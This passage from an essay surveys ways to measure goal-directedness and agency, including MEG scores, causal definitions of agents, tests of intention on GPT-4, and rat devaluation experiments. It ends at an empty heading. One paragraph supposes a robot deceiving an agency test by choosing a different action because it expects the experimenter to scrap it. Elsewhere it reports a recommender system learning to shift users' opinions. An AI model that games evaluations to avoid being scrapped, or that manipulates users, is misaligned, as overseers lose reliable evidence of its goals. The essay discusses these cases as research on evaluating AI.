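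- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what the system actually does, and the maximum picks the model that predicts this best.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. It gets a utility of 1 if it obtains the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With only one decision, every model policy goes toward the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

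where $\beta$ represents competence. A $\beta$ of 0 gives a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the probability approaches 1. The best match for this mouse is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

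MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 per decision, twenty independent decisions would typically favor the goal by about 47 to 1. But unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, the score does not compare goals with fixed rules, so a clockwork mouse whose rule turned it toward cheese four times in five would also score 0.19.

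### Two mice and a scented sponge

An example with two mice shows how MEG responds to changes in the environment. Both mice follow the smell of cheese with probability 0.8, but one wants the cheese and uses the smell only when it has no better information, while the other just follows the smell. Normally the cheese and the smell are at the same end of a corridor. An experimenter then seals the cheese in an airtight box at one end and puts a scented sponge at an end, choosing each location with a separate coin toss. In one version the mice can't tell where the cheese is, and in the other they can see it through a window. MEG gives these scores.

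| Condition | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that follows the smell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and smell together | Cheese 0.19, smell 0.19 | Cheese 0.19, smell 0.19 |
| Cheese moved, mouse can't tell | Cheese 0, smell 0.19 | Cheese 0, smell 0.19 |
| Cheese moved, mouse can see it | Cheese 0.19, smell 0 | Cheese 0, smell 0.19 |

In the second condition, the mice do not detect the change. Neither direction is now more likely to lead to cheese, so the goal of getting cheese no longer predicts which way a mouse will go. The score with respect to cheese therefore drops to zero for both mice, including the one that wants cheese and has been fooled. An evaluator who relied on the scores alone would conclude that both mice have the proximal goal. To follow Dennett, the evaluator would have to calculate the score in the environment that the mouse believes it is in, where the smell still leads to cheese.

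The two mice score differently only under the disclosed change (third row), and only if the experimenter pools trials in which the cheese is with the sponge and trials in which it isn't. If the cheese were always at the opposite end from the sponge, both mice would score 0.19 on both goals, because under the formula reliably avoiding cheese counts as no less goal-directed than reliably finding it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest multiplying the score by −1 when a policy does worse than chance, which would distinguish the two mice here.

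A change before training raises a different problem. New mice raised in corridors where smell was useless might develop different policies, and an observer could score each policy. But none of these three methods has a term for how a policy came about. The causal view that Kenton and colleagues defend makes comparing policies learned in different environments part of the definition of an agent.

The methods also need different data. Orseau and colleagues can use a single record of behavior if the observer has a model of the environment, while McGregor and colleagues need the whole policy. An experimenter can estimate the average in MEG from recorded behavior, but finding the model policies requires running other policies in the environment. Any of these methods can in principle produce a score from one environment, but distinguishing the cheese goal from the smell goal requires trials in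 which the two goals lead to different actions.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps compare clean floors and clean pictures as possible goals of the cleaning robot. If the robot can affect later pictures only by affecting the floor, its score with respect to the floor is at least as high as its score with respect to the pictures, because any utility function for pictures can be rewritten as one for floors. The rewritten function may be strange, however. For example, it may count dirt under a rug as no dirt. The theorem also does not apply if the robot can slide a photograph over its lens.

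### When the best-scoring goal is the wrong one

MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for reaching a goal region on a small grid with a cliff, then measured the policy's MEG. With respect to the true reward, the score was 37.8 when the region was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares, because an easier goal makes success weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. For the four-square region, it found one that scored about 35.

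That utility function rewarded only the nearest goal squares. The policy always went to those squares, so the narrower goal predicted its moves better than the wider goal from which the researchers had calculated the policy. Blocking the nearest squares where the system could see it might distinguish the two goals, since a system with the wider goal would head for another square. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG measures predictive accuracy only in the situations a policy encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the grid.

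The choice of variables matters at least as much. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions from the outcomes the utility function covers. Orseau and colleagues instead give less weight to complicated hypotheses, and Dennett dismisses descriptions that predict nothing we didn't already know.

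### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that problems like these run too deep to fix, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They begin with some odd cases:

- A mouse may or may not be looking for cheese on a grid that has none.
- A stone that craves cheese cannot move.
- A black hole has replaced the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

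In all three, random behavior looks the same as the best possible pursuit of the goal.

MEG gives every policy a score of 0 in these cases, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because we can't infer from the mouse's route whether it wants cheese if no route leads to any. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score of 0 does not distinguish a mouse that has no goal from one that has had no chance to show its goal, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what an agent can do and then measure how fully it uses that ability on a task.

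In their next, harder case, two mice compete for the same cheese and move at the same time, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Game-theoretic methods can solve small games of this kind, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An evaluator can avoid this computation by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating that mouse as part of the other's environment. This gives a usable score against that opponent, but it does not show how the mouse would respond to a different strategy.

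Such cases, and the difficulty of saying exactly which goal a mouse has, lead Rajcic and Søgaard to conclude that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it. They propose simulating groups of agents and watching how goal-directed behavior emerges, without trying to detect particular goals. They do not object to using the existing measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions.

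The conclusion is right that MEG requires a framework, but that does not make the result subjective. Two observers who agree on the environment, the available actions and the candidate goals will calculate the same MEG, whether or not they like to think of mice as having goals. Similarly, a train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. The analogy is imperfect because physicists have simple rules for converting speeds between frames, while nobody has such rules for converting between choices of variables.

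An older reply is that odd cases prove little about ordinary ones. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that concepts like belief need not apply in every conceivable state of the world, because they have meaning only within approximate theories. On this view, it doesn't matter that "wants cheese" doesn't clearly apply to a stone. This reply helps less with AI systems, because evaluators often want to know what a system will do in situations unlike those their theories were built for.

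### The table and the planner

Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs, the planner and the lookup table, make the same moves until someone reverses the rules, so any measure based only on those earlier moves must give them the same score. A complete table may need thousands of entries, while "it plays to win" is short, so an observer comparing the lengths of these descriptions would probably call both programs agents.

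A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the reversal shows the two programs have different goals. On this view, the planner wants to win, and the table program wants three in a row whatever the rules say. That description predicts the table program's moves both before and after the reversal. But it will also fail if someone enlarges the board to four by four and asks for four in a row. The planner can read the new rules and play, while the table has no entry for any position on the larger board.

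Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, has argued that goal-directedness depends on behavior rather than internal structure. On this view, two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, however they work inside. The tic-tac-toe programs behave differently once the rules change, so they are not a counterexample. Critics who favor a structural definition answer that evaluators see only a sample of a system's behavior, and that knowing whether a program contains a table or a search procedure helps them predict the rest. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that examining a system's internals could help show which variables its goals concern, although they considered behavioral methods more practical at the time. Both sides can accept that structure is evidence about unseen behavior, but they still disagree about a table large enough to match a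 planner in every situation. Under Shimi's view, the table is as goal-directed as the planner, but under a structural definition it may not be.

No one could build such a table for most tasks. Chess, for example, has more than $10^{40}$ positions. Dennett observes that small increases in what a system can handle tend to multiply the internal complexity it needs, and that brains must have some compact way around this. A system that copes with a very wide range of new situations is therefore unlikely to be using a table. A tic-tac-toe player could be using one, because the board has at most $3^9$, or 19,683, arrangements. To find out, an evaluator would have to change the rules or look inside the player.

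## The causal view that an agent would act differently if its actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any rock could, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

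Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticize compression measures such as the one by Orseau and colleagues. These measures are based only on what a system actually does, so they might count a lucky fit as a goal. The causal test also differs from the cyberneticians' test, because it checks whether the rule a system follows would change if its actions had other effects. A thermostat compensates for an open window by turning on the heat, but it follows the same rule as before.

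### A mouse on an icy floor

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right without knowing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

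$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and knows these odds will choose right.

An experimenter now changes $q$ to 0.1. A mouse that doesn't know about the change still chooses right and finds the cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that does know chooses left, which brings the probability back to 0.70. The two mice may want exactly the same thing even though they choose differently.

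To state the difference formally, Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variables. *Object-level variables* take a value in every round. In this example, these are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each has a *mechanism variable*, marked with a tilde, that specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ sets $p$, and $\tilde U$ sets $q$.

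Moving the cheese for a single round is an object-level intervention, which comes too late for the mouse's rule to adapt. The rule can adapt when $q$ is changed in every round and the mouse has time to learn the new odds, which is an intervention on a mechanism. The definition covers only how the rule responds to mechanism changes that the system can take into account, so the uninformed mouse's unchanged behavior is no evidence that it isn't an agent.

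Even an informed agent may have no reason to change. The advantage of choosing right over choosing left works out as

$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

which is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ at the start. If $q$ falls only to 0.6, the advantage is still 0.1, and the mouse should carry on. It should also carry on if $q$ falls to 0.1 while the ice gets so bad that it usually sends the mouse the wrong way ($p = 0.25$), because the two changes cancel out. Carrying on after a disclosed change counts against a goal only if the change made some other action better for that goal.

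### What the mouse wants and what it merely uses

Kenton and colleagues draw these relationships in a *mechanised causal graph*. For the mouse, it contains the following arrows, along with one from each mechanism to its own variable:

- $D \to X \to U$
- $\tilde X \to \tilde D$
- $\tilde U \to \tilde D$

The last two mean that the mouse's rule responds both to the ice and to the usual place of the cheese. But the mouse presumably cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. To check, the experimenter can start handing out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up, and let the mouse learn this. If the presumption is right, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, and the arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ will disappear. The same kind of test can't remove the arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because in this graph $U$ has no further effects to cut.

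A second test checks whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. The experimenter now puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that chose for the sake of cheese no longer has a reason to adapt its choice to where the cheese is. This test rules out things that merely react, such as a rubber plug that swells in warm water. The plug changes size when someone alters the plumbing, but it would swell just as much if its size made no difference to the flow.

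An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is *terminal* if it remains when $W$ is cut off from everything $W$ affects, but disappears when $V$ is cut off from everything $V$ affects. Terminal arrows into an agent's decision rule show what the agent wants as an end, and the other arrows into the rule show what it uses as a means.

The same cuts could help show what the cleaning robot wants. Its actions affect the dirt left on the floor, which affects the last picture it takes. Suppose it has always switched to whichever detergent cleans the floor best. Its owner now tells it that a stock photograph will replace the last picture, whatever state the floor is in, though it will still have its earlier pictures to work from. A robot that wants a clean floor should go on choosing the best detergent, while one that wants only a clean last picture would no longer have a reason to. This test works only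 if the robot can understand what its owner tells it. If the manufacturer instead put the stock photograph into training and rewarded the last picture, the result would show what that training favors, which may differ from what the existing robot wants.

### Finding agents by experiment

In principle, an experimenter could discover the whole graph without knowing in advance which variables are decisions. In Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm, the experimenter takes each pair of variables in turn, at both levels, and holds all the others fixed. The experimenter then changes one of the pair and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. The two cuts then show which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

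The next algorithm identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow points out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility, and the mouse's position $X$ is neither. If no mechanism in a system responds to any other, the system contains no agents.

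This takes a lot of work. Even if each of the mouse's six variables had only two possible values, there would be 30 ordered pairs of variables and 16 settings of the other four for each pair, or up to 480 comparisons. The mouse would also need time to learn in many of them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together give the correct result under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
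2. Every agent maximizes its expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. Agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, so they never switch for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The assumption that agents always maximize expected utility is the hardest for real animals and machines to meet. A mouse that wants cheese but can't understand ice won't adapt to the ice, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it doesn't care where it ends up. The fourth assumption stipulates that there are no false positives. So the theorem shows that experiments can distinguish ideal agents from things that never adapt for the sake of an outcome. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find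 decisions, but they may also label other things as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues give two cases that violate the first assumption. If a person and a robot share one utility, the algorithms identify them as a single agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only through another agent's response to its policy, the algorithms fail to detect it.

### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

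A thermostat fails the causal test on its own, because it would not act differently if someone altered its heater to cool the room. It passes only when considered together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally does not count as one, because it is fixed once training ends.

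Oddly, this view can count a rock as part of an agent. Suppose one rock falls into a pipe and happens to fit, while a plumber picks an identical rock to block an identical pipe. On this view, the plumber and the second rock together are an agent, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. But the two rocks will behave identically from now on, whatever happens to their pipes. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a training process would have adapted can infer what the training was selecting for, but not that the finished model will adapt when its own actions start to have different effects.

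In online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical system, and that it is strange to call a system together with the process that created it an agent. Another asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it wants to save its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that people would have evolved other reflexes in a different environment, so he traced the reflex's agency to evolution, as he traced the thermostat's to its designers. He said the same about the ant. But he also wanted a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and the ant probably wouldn't quite.

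Evaluators need the distinction Everitt wants, since they usually assess finished systems. It also makes whether a system counts as an agent depend on how quickly it adapts. In an online post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, borrow a scale from Dennett. *Darwinian* agents adapt by evolution, *Skinnerian* ones by experience, *Popperian* ones by planning and *Gregorian* ones by learning from others. A species may take many generations to grow warmer fur, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The post suggests measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it then performs, and how wide a range of changes it can handle.

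### Models that adapt within a conversation

Language models can respond to new instructions within a single conversation, although their policies seem frozen because their weights don't normally change while people use them. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the Gregorian level because of this responsiveness and because the models learn so much from human writing during training.

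Whether such a model counts as an agent depends on what we call its decision rule. Let $c$ be a description of the situation that a user gives at the start, and $h$ everything that happens afterwards. The model's rule for the rest of the conversation is

$$\pi_c(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid c, h)$$

Training has fixed $\pi$, so if the decision rule is $\pi$, the model can't adapt and isn't an agent. But $\pi_c$ can change whenever $c$ does. If $\pi_c$ is the rule and each conversation is a new round of the game, then a model passes the causal test when it reads that its actions have different effects and acts accordingly, even though its weights haven't changed. The rule $\pi_c$ is more useful for predicting what the model will do, because users can change $c$ with each new conversation.

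A change of wording can also change a model's answer without the model working out any effects. Suppose an evaluator describes the mouse's game to a model, says the cheese is on the left in nine rounds out of ten, and asks the model to find it. The model might choose left only because the word "left" appears next to "cheese". So the evaluator should also try a version in which the ice sends the mouse to the wrong square three times in four, which makes choosing right the better option. If the model chooses left on normal ice and right on the treacherous ice, that is better evidence that its choices depend on their effects.

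### Who chooses the variables?

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeler includes. In their example, the variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeler leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. The three graphs describe the same events in more or less detail, and none is wrong.

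Critics also objected that physical systems don't come divided into objects and mechanisms, so someone has to decide what counts as a policy before the experiments can begin. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on such a division, but he pointed to an appendix that derives one from repetition, treating what varies between rounds as object-level and what persists as a mechanism. In its example, a program repeatedly chooses an arm on a slot machine and receives a reward. The program's policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If the modeler drops the first round's choice and reward from the graph and merges each mechanism across rounds, an arrow remains from the mechanism behind the reward to the program's policy.

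This works well for slow learners. But as one critic noted, people can change their whole policy after a single event, and others can expect them to. The modeler then has to choose how long a round lasts, and that choice can change the conclusion, as it does for language models.

The critics also doubted that anyone could run the experiments on a real system. Everitt replied that the work's main value is conceptual, and that being able to run the experiments in principle is enough to give claims about agents a definite meaning. He didn't expect an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, at least not yet. His defense is reasonable, but the paper's language about empirical data and real systems suggests more than he claims here.

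Earlier work, such as *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), took for granted who the agent was and what it wanted, and examined which variables it had an incentive to control. For instance, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online may have an incentive to control attendance, but not whether students fall ill, because the decision doesn't affect illness.

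Some of the same researchers had used such diagrams to argue for a safer recommender system. Its utility would be the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so it would seem to have no incentive to change those opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would make different predictions, and the system would learn a different policy. The policy therefore adapts to how recommendations change people's opinions, which is a sign of goal-directed influence. The ordinary diagram doesn't show this because it leaves out the mechanisms.

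### Agents made of parts with other goals

Reinforcement learning systems often combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get good ratings from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither aims at the reward itself, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithms identify two agents. But the system as a whole works to get reward, and a coarser graph without the critic shows a single agent with that goal.

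Kenton and colleagues called both graphs accurate but did not prove that the two are consistent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the proof by showing that interventions in the detailed graph have the same results as the matching interventions in the coarser one, and that in the coarser graph the actor's choice is the best response for an agent whose goal is reward.

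They also define agents relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. By that definition even the rock is an agent, since anything it does is a best response if its utility is the same whatever happens. So they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behavior changes when some of the other mechanisms change, which excludes the rock. They then prove that a coarser description can't create a non-trivial agent out of parts whose own mechanisms never respond to anything. The proof requires that the description not merge different values of whatever the supposed agent responds to. Under these conditions, the choice of variables can still change whether a decision is attributed to a thermometer or to its blueprint, but it can't turn a heap of rocks into a non-trivial agent.

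Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group behaves like a single agent. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility. When countries adopted the median vote, the average error was 0.14, compared with 1.25 for assuming no change. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the average error was 5.1, slightly worse than the 4.6 for assuming no change.

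### From agents to intentions

A system that adapts has goals of some kind, but evaluators also want to know which effects of a particular action it intended. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention causally. Roughly, someone who does $a$ intends an outcome if they would not have done $a$ had $a$ not affected that outcome.

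The rough version fails when an agent has more than one reason to act. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Suppose each death is worth 50 units of utility to him and he faces no risk of prison. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The rough version therefore implies that he intended neither death.

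The full definition looks at sets of outcomes. Let $R$ be a set of alternative actions, and let $u(a', O_a)$ be the agent's utility from doing $a'$ if the outcomes in the set $O$ came out as they would have under $a$. The agent intends to affect everything in $O$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a' \in R} \mathbb{E}[u(a', O_a)]$$

and this is false for every smaller part of $O$. Planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis. With Rufus's death guaranteed, not planting it is worth 50, which isn't enough to change his mind. With both deaths guaranteed, not planting it is worth 100, so he has no reason left to plant it. He therefore intended both.

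An experimenter who removed only one of Louis's two reasons at a time would see the same behavior each time and might wrongly conclude that neither was a reason. Similarly, if an AI system keeps acting the same way after learning that one outcome is already certain, that outcome may still have been one of several things it wanted.

Which effects an agent intends also depends on the alternative its action is compared with. In another of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both effects. If the alternative is a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

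In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) objects that this approach assumes people maximize utility. He would rather find out what people are trying to do from how they act, and judge afterwards whether their behavior was rational. To learn whether people light fires for heat or for light, he suggests watching whether they light them in rooms that are already warm or already bright. If they light fires in bright rooms but not in warm ones, they want the heat.

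A thermostat passes Compagno's test for heat, since it leaves the heater off in a warm room. It fails the causal test for agents because it doesn't adapt if the heater starts cooling the room. Compagno acknowledges that his method can't show that something is an action, and that people could use it to say that a thermostat intends a warm room. Checking whether a behavior stops once an outcome is guaranteed is a good way to find out which effect a known agent wants, but it's weaker evidence that something is an agent.

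In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result. Suppose a recommender system does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, something it can't cause. The earlier definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in this case. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch only where its recommendation determines whether they do.

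They then give a version that an observer can test without knowing a system's beliefs or utility. The system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed, again allowing for smallest sets of outcomes. They prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs and utility if the system acts optimally under every possible intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

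Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. It had therefore intended, by the definition, for the user to get help. In another test, the researchers told the model to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept giving them if the user said "apple" instead.

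For these tests, Ward and colleagues counted any reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. This standard is generous, since a thermostat's output also changes when the room is already warm, even though its rule stays the same. The tests are more convincing for GPT-4 because it could also adapt to many other changes in its instructions.

In another of their tests, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to know already. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named it, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding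 harm. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4 whatever GPT-4 did, but it also gave GPT-4 information about the request. A fairer comparison would mention C-4 in both versions and vary only whether the user already knew how to make it.

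## What happens when the system is told of the change

The message about C-4 was a poor test because it gave GPT-4 two pieces of information at once. The Intentional Agency Experiment, a thought experiment proposed on an online forum, is meant to change one thing at a time. The experimenter guesses a goal, works out which available action is most likely to achieve it, and lets the subject choose. If the subject picks a different action, the experimenter concludes that it doesn't have the goal. If the subject picks the best action, the experimenter tells it that this action has no chance of working and lets it choose again. The process repeats until the subject passes over the best remaining action or has none left. The more rounds it lasts, the more agency the experimenter attributes to the subject.

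### A robot with three ways to clean

Suppose the cleaning robot has dirt in front of it and three things it can do.

| Action | Chance of a clean floor | Chance of a clean camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the dirt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sweep it out of the door | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pull a rug over it | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The robot should vacuum first, whether its goal is a clean floor or a clean image. Once the experimenter tells it that the vacuum's motor has burned out, a robot with the floor goal should sweep, while one with the image goal should use the rug. If each robot takes its best remaining action with probability 0.9, sweeping favors the floor goal by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If the experimenter adds that the broom is broken too, only the rug is left, and choosing it reveals very little about the robot's goal.

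A robot that picks at random would vacuum and then sweep with probability $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$. A robot with the floor goal would do so with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so these two choices favor the floor goal over random choice by only about 5 to 1. The test is harder to pass by luck when there are more actions. With five, a random chooser gets the whole order right one time in 120.

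A robot that follows the fixed list "vacuum, broom, rug" would also pass. To rule that out, the experimenter has to change the order, for instance by spilling wet mud, which clogs the vacuum but can be pushed outside with a broom.

The inventor accepts that real subjects may reason badly or lack information, and would let the test continue if the subject's choice is close to the best one. A subject may also infer more than it is told. For example, a robot told that the vacuum will fail might suspect a power cut and change its plans because of that. To avoid this, the inventor proposes having the subject imagine that an all-powerful being intervenes at the last moment to prevent the goal from being achieved and changes nothing else.

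The inventor admits that the method fails if the subject knows about the test and tries to deceive the experimenter, and has no remedy for this. For example, a robot with the image goal might sweep because it expects the experimenter to scrap any robot that touches the rug.

In the discussion that followed, a critic asked how the test distinguishes an ant from a rock that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The test assumes a list of possible actions and can't show whether a rock could have floated instead. The inventor replied that only something that can consider a hypothetical situation has actions in the required sense. That excludes both the rock and the ant. The closest substitute for telling an ant of a change is to block its path to some sugar.

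On all four views, the switch from vacuum to broom is evidence of a goal, but the views differ on what counts as telling the system of the change. For the cyberneticians, an error reaching the system's sensors is enough. To find out whether a goal concerns inputs or the world, an experimenter has to reveal how the inputs have stopped matching the world, as when someone tells Powers's volunteer about the prism. From the intentional stance, a subject knows whatever a rational subject would have concluded from its experience. On the causal view, any process that lets the policy adapt counts, which for a thermostat means informing its designers. These differences matter a great deal in animal research, because an experimenter can inform a rat only by arranging for it to experience something.

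### Telling a rat that its food has gone bad

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and the others ill after eating the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to one of the foods. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Psychologists call this design *outcome devaluation*.

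The test has to be run without food because a rat that tasted something disgusting right after each press could learn from that alone to stop pressing. Both groups begin the test with the same box, the same lever, and no food, so only their earlier histories differ. Past rewards had strengthened simple rules such as "press when you see the lever", and nothing had weakened them, since no rat had ever become ill from food it had just earned with a press. The natural explanation for the drop in pressing is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

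The rats in the comparison group had also been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. A later test in which the rats could earn food again confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In a second experiment, the two foods alternated within every session, so the box was equally associated with both.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats timing as the crucial sign of whether a goal controls an action. If it does, the animal will not perform the action even at the first opportunity after the goal loses its value. The review's example uses satiety instead of illness. An animal that has eaten its fill of one food stops working for it but usually still wants others.

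A second design, *contingency degradation*, leaves the food as good as ever but makes the action pointless. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then began to deliver the same kind of pellet, with the same 1-in-20 chance, in every second without a press. The difference that pressing makes is

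$$P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{no press}) = 0.05 - 0.05 = 0$$

whereas before it was 0.05. In a 20-minute session, a rat can expect about 60 pellets whether it presses every second or never.

Free food also makes an animal less hungry, which could by itself reduce pressing. The comparison sessions therefore used free pellets of a different kind from the ones the lever produced, so pressing still affected which food the rat got. *Controlling one's world* describes the same precaution in an experiment on primates with two kinds of juice.

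*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* states the usual requirement that a goal-directed action must depend on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between the action and its outcome. Devaluation tests the first dependence and degradation tests the second, much as an experimenter could move the mouse's cheese or change the ice. But degradation takes several sessions, in which the rat experiences what happens when it presses and when it doesn't, so an animal that merely kept a running score for each action would eventually adapt too. Devaluation is better evidence that an animal used its knowledge of the outcome, because its behavior has to change before it has any new experience of the action.

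### Pressing for food it no longer wants

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports Adams's finding that rats with moderate training respond to devaluation, while rats with very long training keep pressing the lever. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a *habit*.

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever after learning that the food is bad shows behavioral invariance after a disclosed change. The rat may refuse the food if someone offers it, so its knowledge of the food probably no longer controls this one action. A test of goal-directedness may therefore give different results for different behaviors of the same animal. The pressing doesn't show that the rat still wants the food, that it values pressing the lever for its own sake, or that it lacks goals in general.

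Long training doesn't reliably produce habits, however:

- Rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed a lever for alcohol. After at least 100 training sessions, they still pressed less if they had just had free access to it.
- *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports an effect of devaluation after 16 sessions but not after 2 or 8, and the effect disappeared again with more extended training.
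- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive within a few sessions when the appearance of the lever signaled each trial.
- *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to create habits in people through experiments.

How often a behavior has been repeated is a poor guide to whether it still depends on its outcome. To find out, an experimenter has to devalue the outcome and see whether the behavior changes.

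### Chicks in a looking-glass room

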